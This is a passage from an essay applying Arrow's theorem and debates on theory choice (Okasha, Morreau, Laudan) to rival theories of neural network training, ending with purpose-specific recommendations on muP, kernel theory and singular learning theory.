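Multiplying the scores solves part of this problem. The products are 108 for kernel, 64 for mean-field and 80 for singular, and doubling every score for fit doubles all three, which leaves their order unchanged. This method needs only percentage comparisons, such as "10% less general but 15% more accurate", although each scale must have a true zero. But someone who cares more about fit could square those scores before multiplying, which would change the products to 324, 512 and 400 and put mean-field theory first. Okasha accepts that avoiding Arrow's result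 this way seems to bring back Kuhn's problem of having many acceptable rules and no agreed way to choose among them.

Okasha's main example of such a rule is Bayesian and multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability the theory gives to the data. Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, asks where simplicity, scope and fruitfulness enter this calculation. If they help set the probabilities, scientists need a rule for combining them, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but biologists of the 1940s could not do this when debating whether genes consist of protein or DNA.

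Okasha (2015) replies in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* that there is little real disagreement, because the original claim was only that scores work in some cases. General theories of neural networks do not seem to be one of those cases. Researchers can measure prediction error and computing time, but nobody has a scale for how many percentage points of error an extension to a new architecture is worth.

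A less demanding method is to grade theories in words. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes grading every theory on every criterion with the same short list of words and comparing the median grades. If two medians are equal, the grades on either side of them break the tie. In one example, Ptolemy's theory gets Good, Good and Fair, and Copernicus's gets Very Good, Good and Bad. Both medians are Good, and Ptolemy's theory wins the tie-break because its grades are closer together. If the weight of simplicity is doubled, Copernicus's theory wins instead.

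We can try this method on the earlier scores for scope, unification, simplicity and fruitfulness. The kernel limit and mean-field theory each have two Highs and two Mediums, so they tie for first, ahead of singular learning theory, compression and implicit bias. Doubling the weight of simplicity puts the kernel limit first, and doubling the weight of fruitfulness puts mean-field theory first. The method also assumes that a High for scope is worth as much as a High for simplicity, which is hard to justify. The scores also leave out the theories' predictive records, so the tie is not evidence that both are equally likely to be true.

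### Limits on the possible rankings

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings could occur. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that this makes no sense for theories. A voter could have preferred another candidate, but the simpler of two theories could not have been the more complex one. New data can change only how well the theories fit. There are 47,293 ways to rank seven theories if we allow ties, so two criteria give more than 2 billion combinations. In Morreau's small model of science, at most 511 of them can occur.

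In the 2015 reply, Okasha accepted the criticism but pointed out that Arrow's result also holds for many restricted sets of rankings. The economist John Weymark had settled one case, in which there are two criteria, no ties are allowed, and one criterion's ranking of the theories is fixed. He showed that an acceptable rule exists in that case, but that among any three theories, a single criterion always decides at least one of the pairs. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* cites a 2019 paper by James Nguyen as confirming that Morreau's restriction avoids Arrow's result.

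Morreau also found that the impossibility result can apply again if the rule must treat all theories alike and the available theories are varied enough. The solution may therefore be to weigh the criteria differently in different fields, such as ecology and physics.

Majority voting can still fail in the example under Morreau's restriction, because the ranking for fit could produce the circle even if the rankings for ease and generality could never change. Ease of calculation also isn't really fixed, since it depends on the available algorithms. Before 2019, nobody had an efficient way to calculate the exact kernel of a convolutional network.

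### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Combining the criteria is easier if we ask what we are choosing a theory for. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, which means working on it to find out how good it can become. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, describes and criticizes Laudan's suggestion that it is rational to pursue the research tradition with the highest rate of progress. Suppose an older tradition has solved 20 problems, but only one in the last five years, and a newer one has solved four, all in that time. A researcher could accept the older tradition's theory for now and still work on the newer one.

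The rate of progress is a rough guide because it depends on how many people work in each tradition and on who decides what counts as a solved problem.

The distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it clears up part of the argument over singular learning theory. Jesse Hoogland gave a reason to pursue it when he called it the most promising route to a theory of deep learning, and Ege Erdil set a condition for accepting it when he demanded out-of-sample predictions, so they can both be right. The theory is worth pursuing because the crossover formula gives researchers something to test, but until such tests succeed on ordinary networks, it is too early to accept it as an explanation of how they train.

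Kuhn saw an advantage in disagreement, because a community spreads its risk when its members back different theories. A funder can do the same by dividing its money among theories, so it does not need a complete ranking. Boyer-Kassem notes, though, that an individual usually has to choose one theory to work on. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* adds that a field can agree on a theory only if its members eventually move from pursuing theories to accepting one. Agreement is easy when one theory is better on every criterion, as Newton's was compared with Descartes's physics of colliding bodies, but no theory of neural networks has that advantage over its rivals.

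### Choosing for a stated purpose

Judging theories for a particular purpose gives us a reason to weigh some criteria heavily and ignore others. We may even use a single criterion, which is harmless if we do not use the same rule for every other purpose. However, judging by purpose means we can't say which theory is best overall. We also have to state the purpose before comparing the theories, as we do with the boundaries between regimes.

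**Setting learning rates.** Someone about to train a large model needs to find good settings with little compute. Feature-learning limits rank first here because they led to muP. A sensible procedure is to tune small models at two or three widths and copy the learning rate to the large model only if the best value has stopped changing with width. If the large run is much longer than the small ones, the learning rate needs a separate correction.

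For this purpose, a formula with no theory behind it is a serious competitor to muP. If there is enough money to train a series of models and fit a curve, the curve may work better, as it has for some large models. Whether muP works for the reasons its inventors gave matters mainly when the new model differs from anything tested, because those reasons are then the only guide to whether it will still work.

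Someone who wants to explain why networks generalize to new data should give most weight to accuracy and to predictions that could have failed. They should ignore ease of calculation and give very little weight to muP's success. The choice of theory then depends on the regime. For a very wide network that stays close to its linearization, they should accept kernel theory because it predicts learning curves well.

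I would not accept any of the five theories as a complete explanation of an ordinary image classifier trained from scratch. The sampling experiments support the more limited conclusion that both the architecture and the optimizer contribute when the training set is small. A researcher could reasonably pursue either the simplicity bias account or the implicit bias account from there, but both lack measurements showing that real data suit the solutions networks tend to learn.

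Someone studying stages of training needs quantities that change during training and can show transitions that aren't visible in the loss curve. Singular learning theory does better here than in the other two cases because it provides such a quantity, the local learning coefficient. Researchers can reasonably use it as a measurement without accepting the theory's explanation of why training moves from one stage to the next. They should check that any change in the estimated coefficient persists under different sampler settings.

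Predicting the stages in advance requires other tools, such as the exact solutions for deep linear networks. Researchers can study grokking by varying the output scale, following the lazy-to-rich account.
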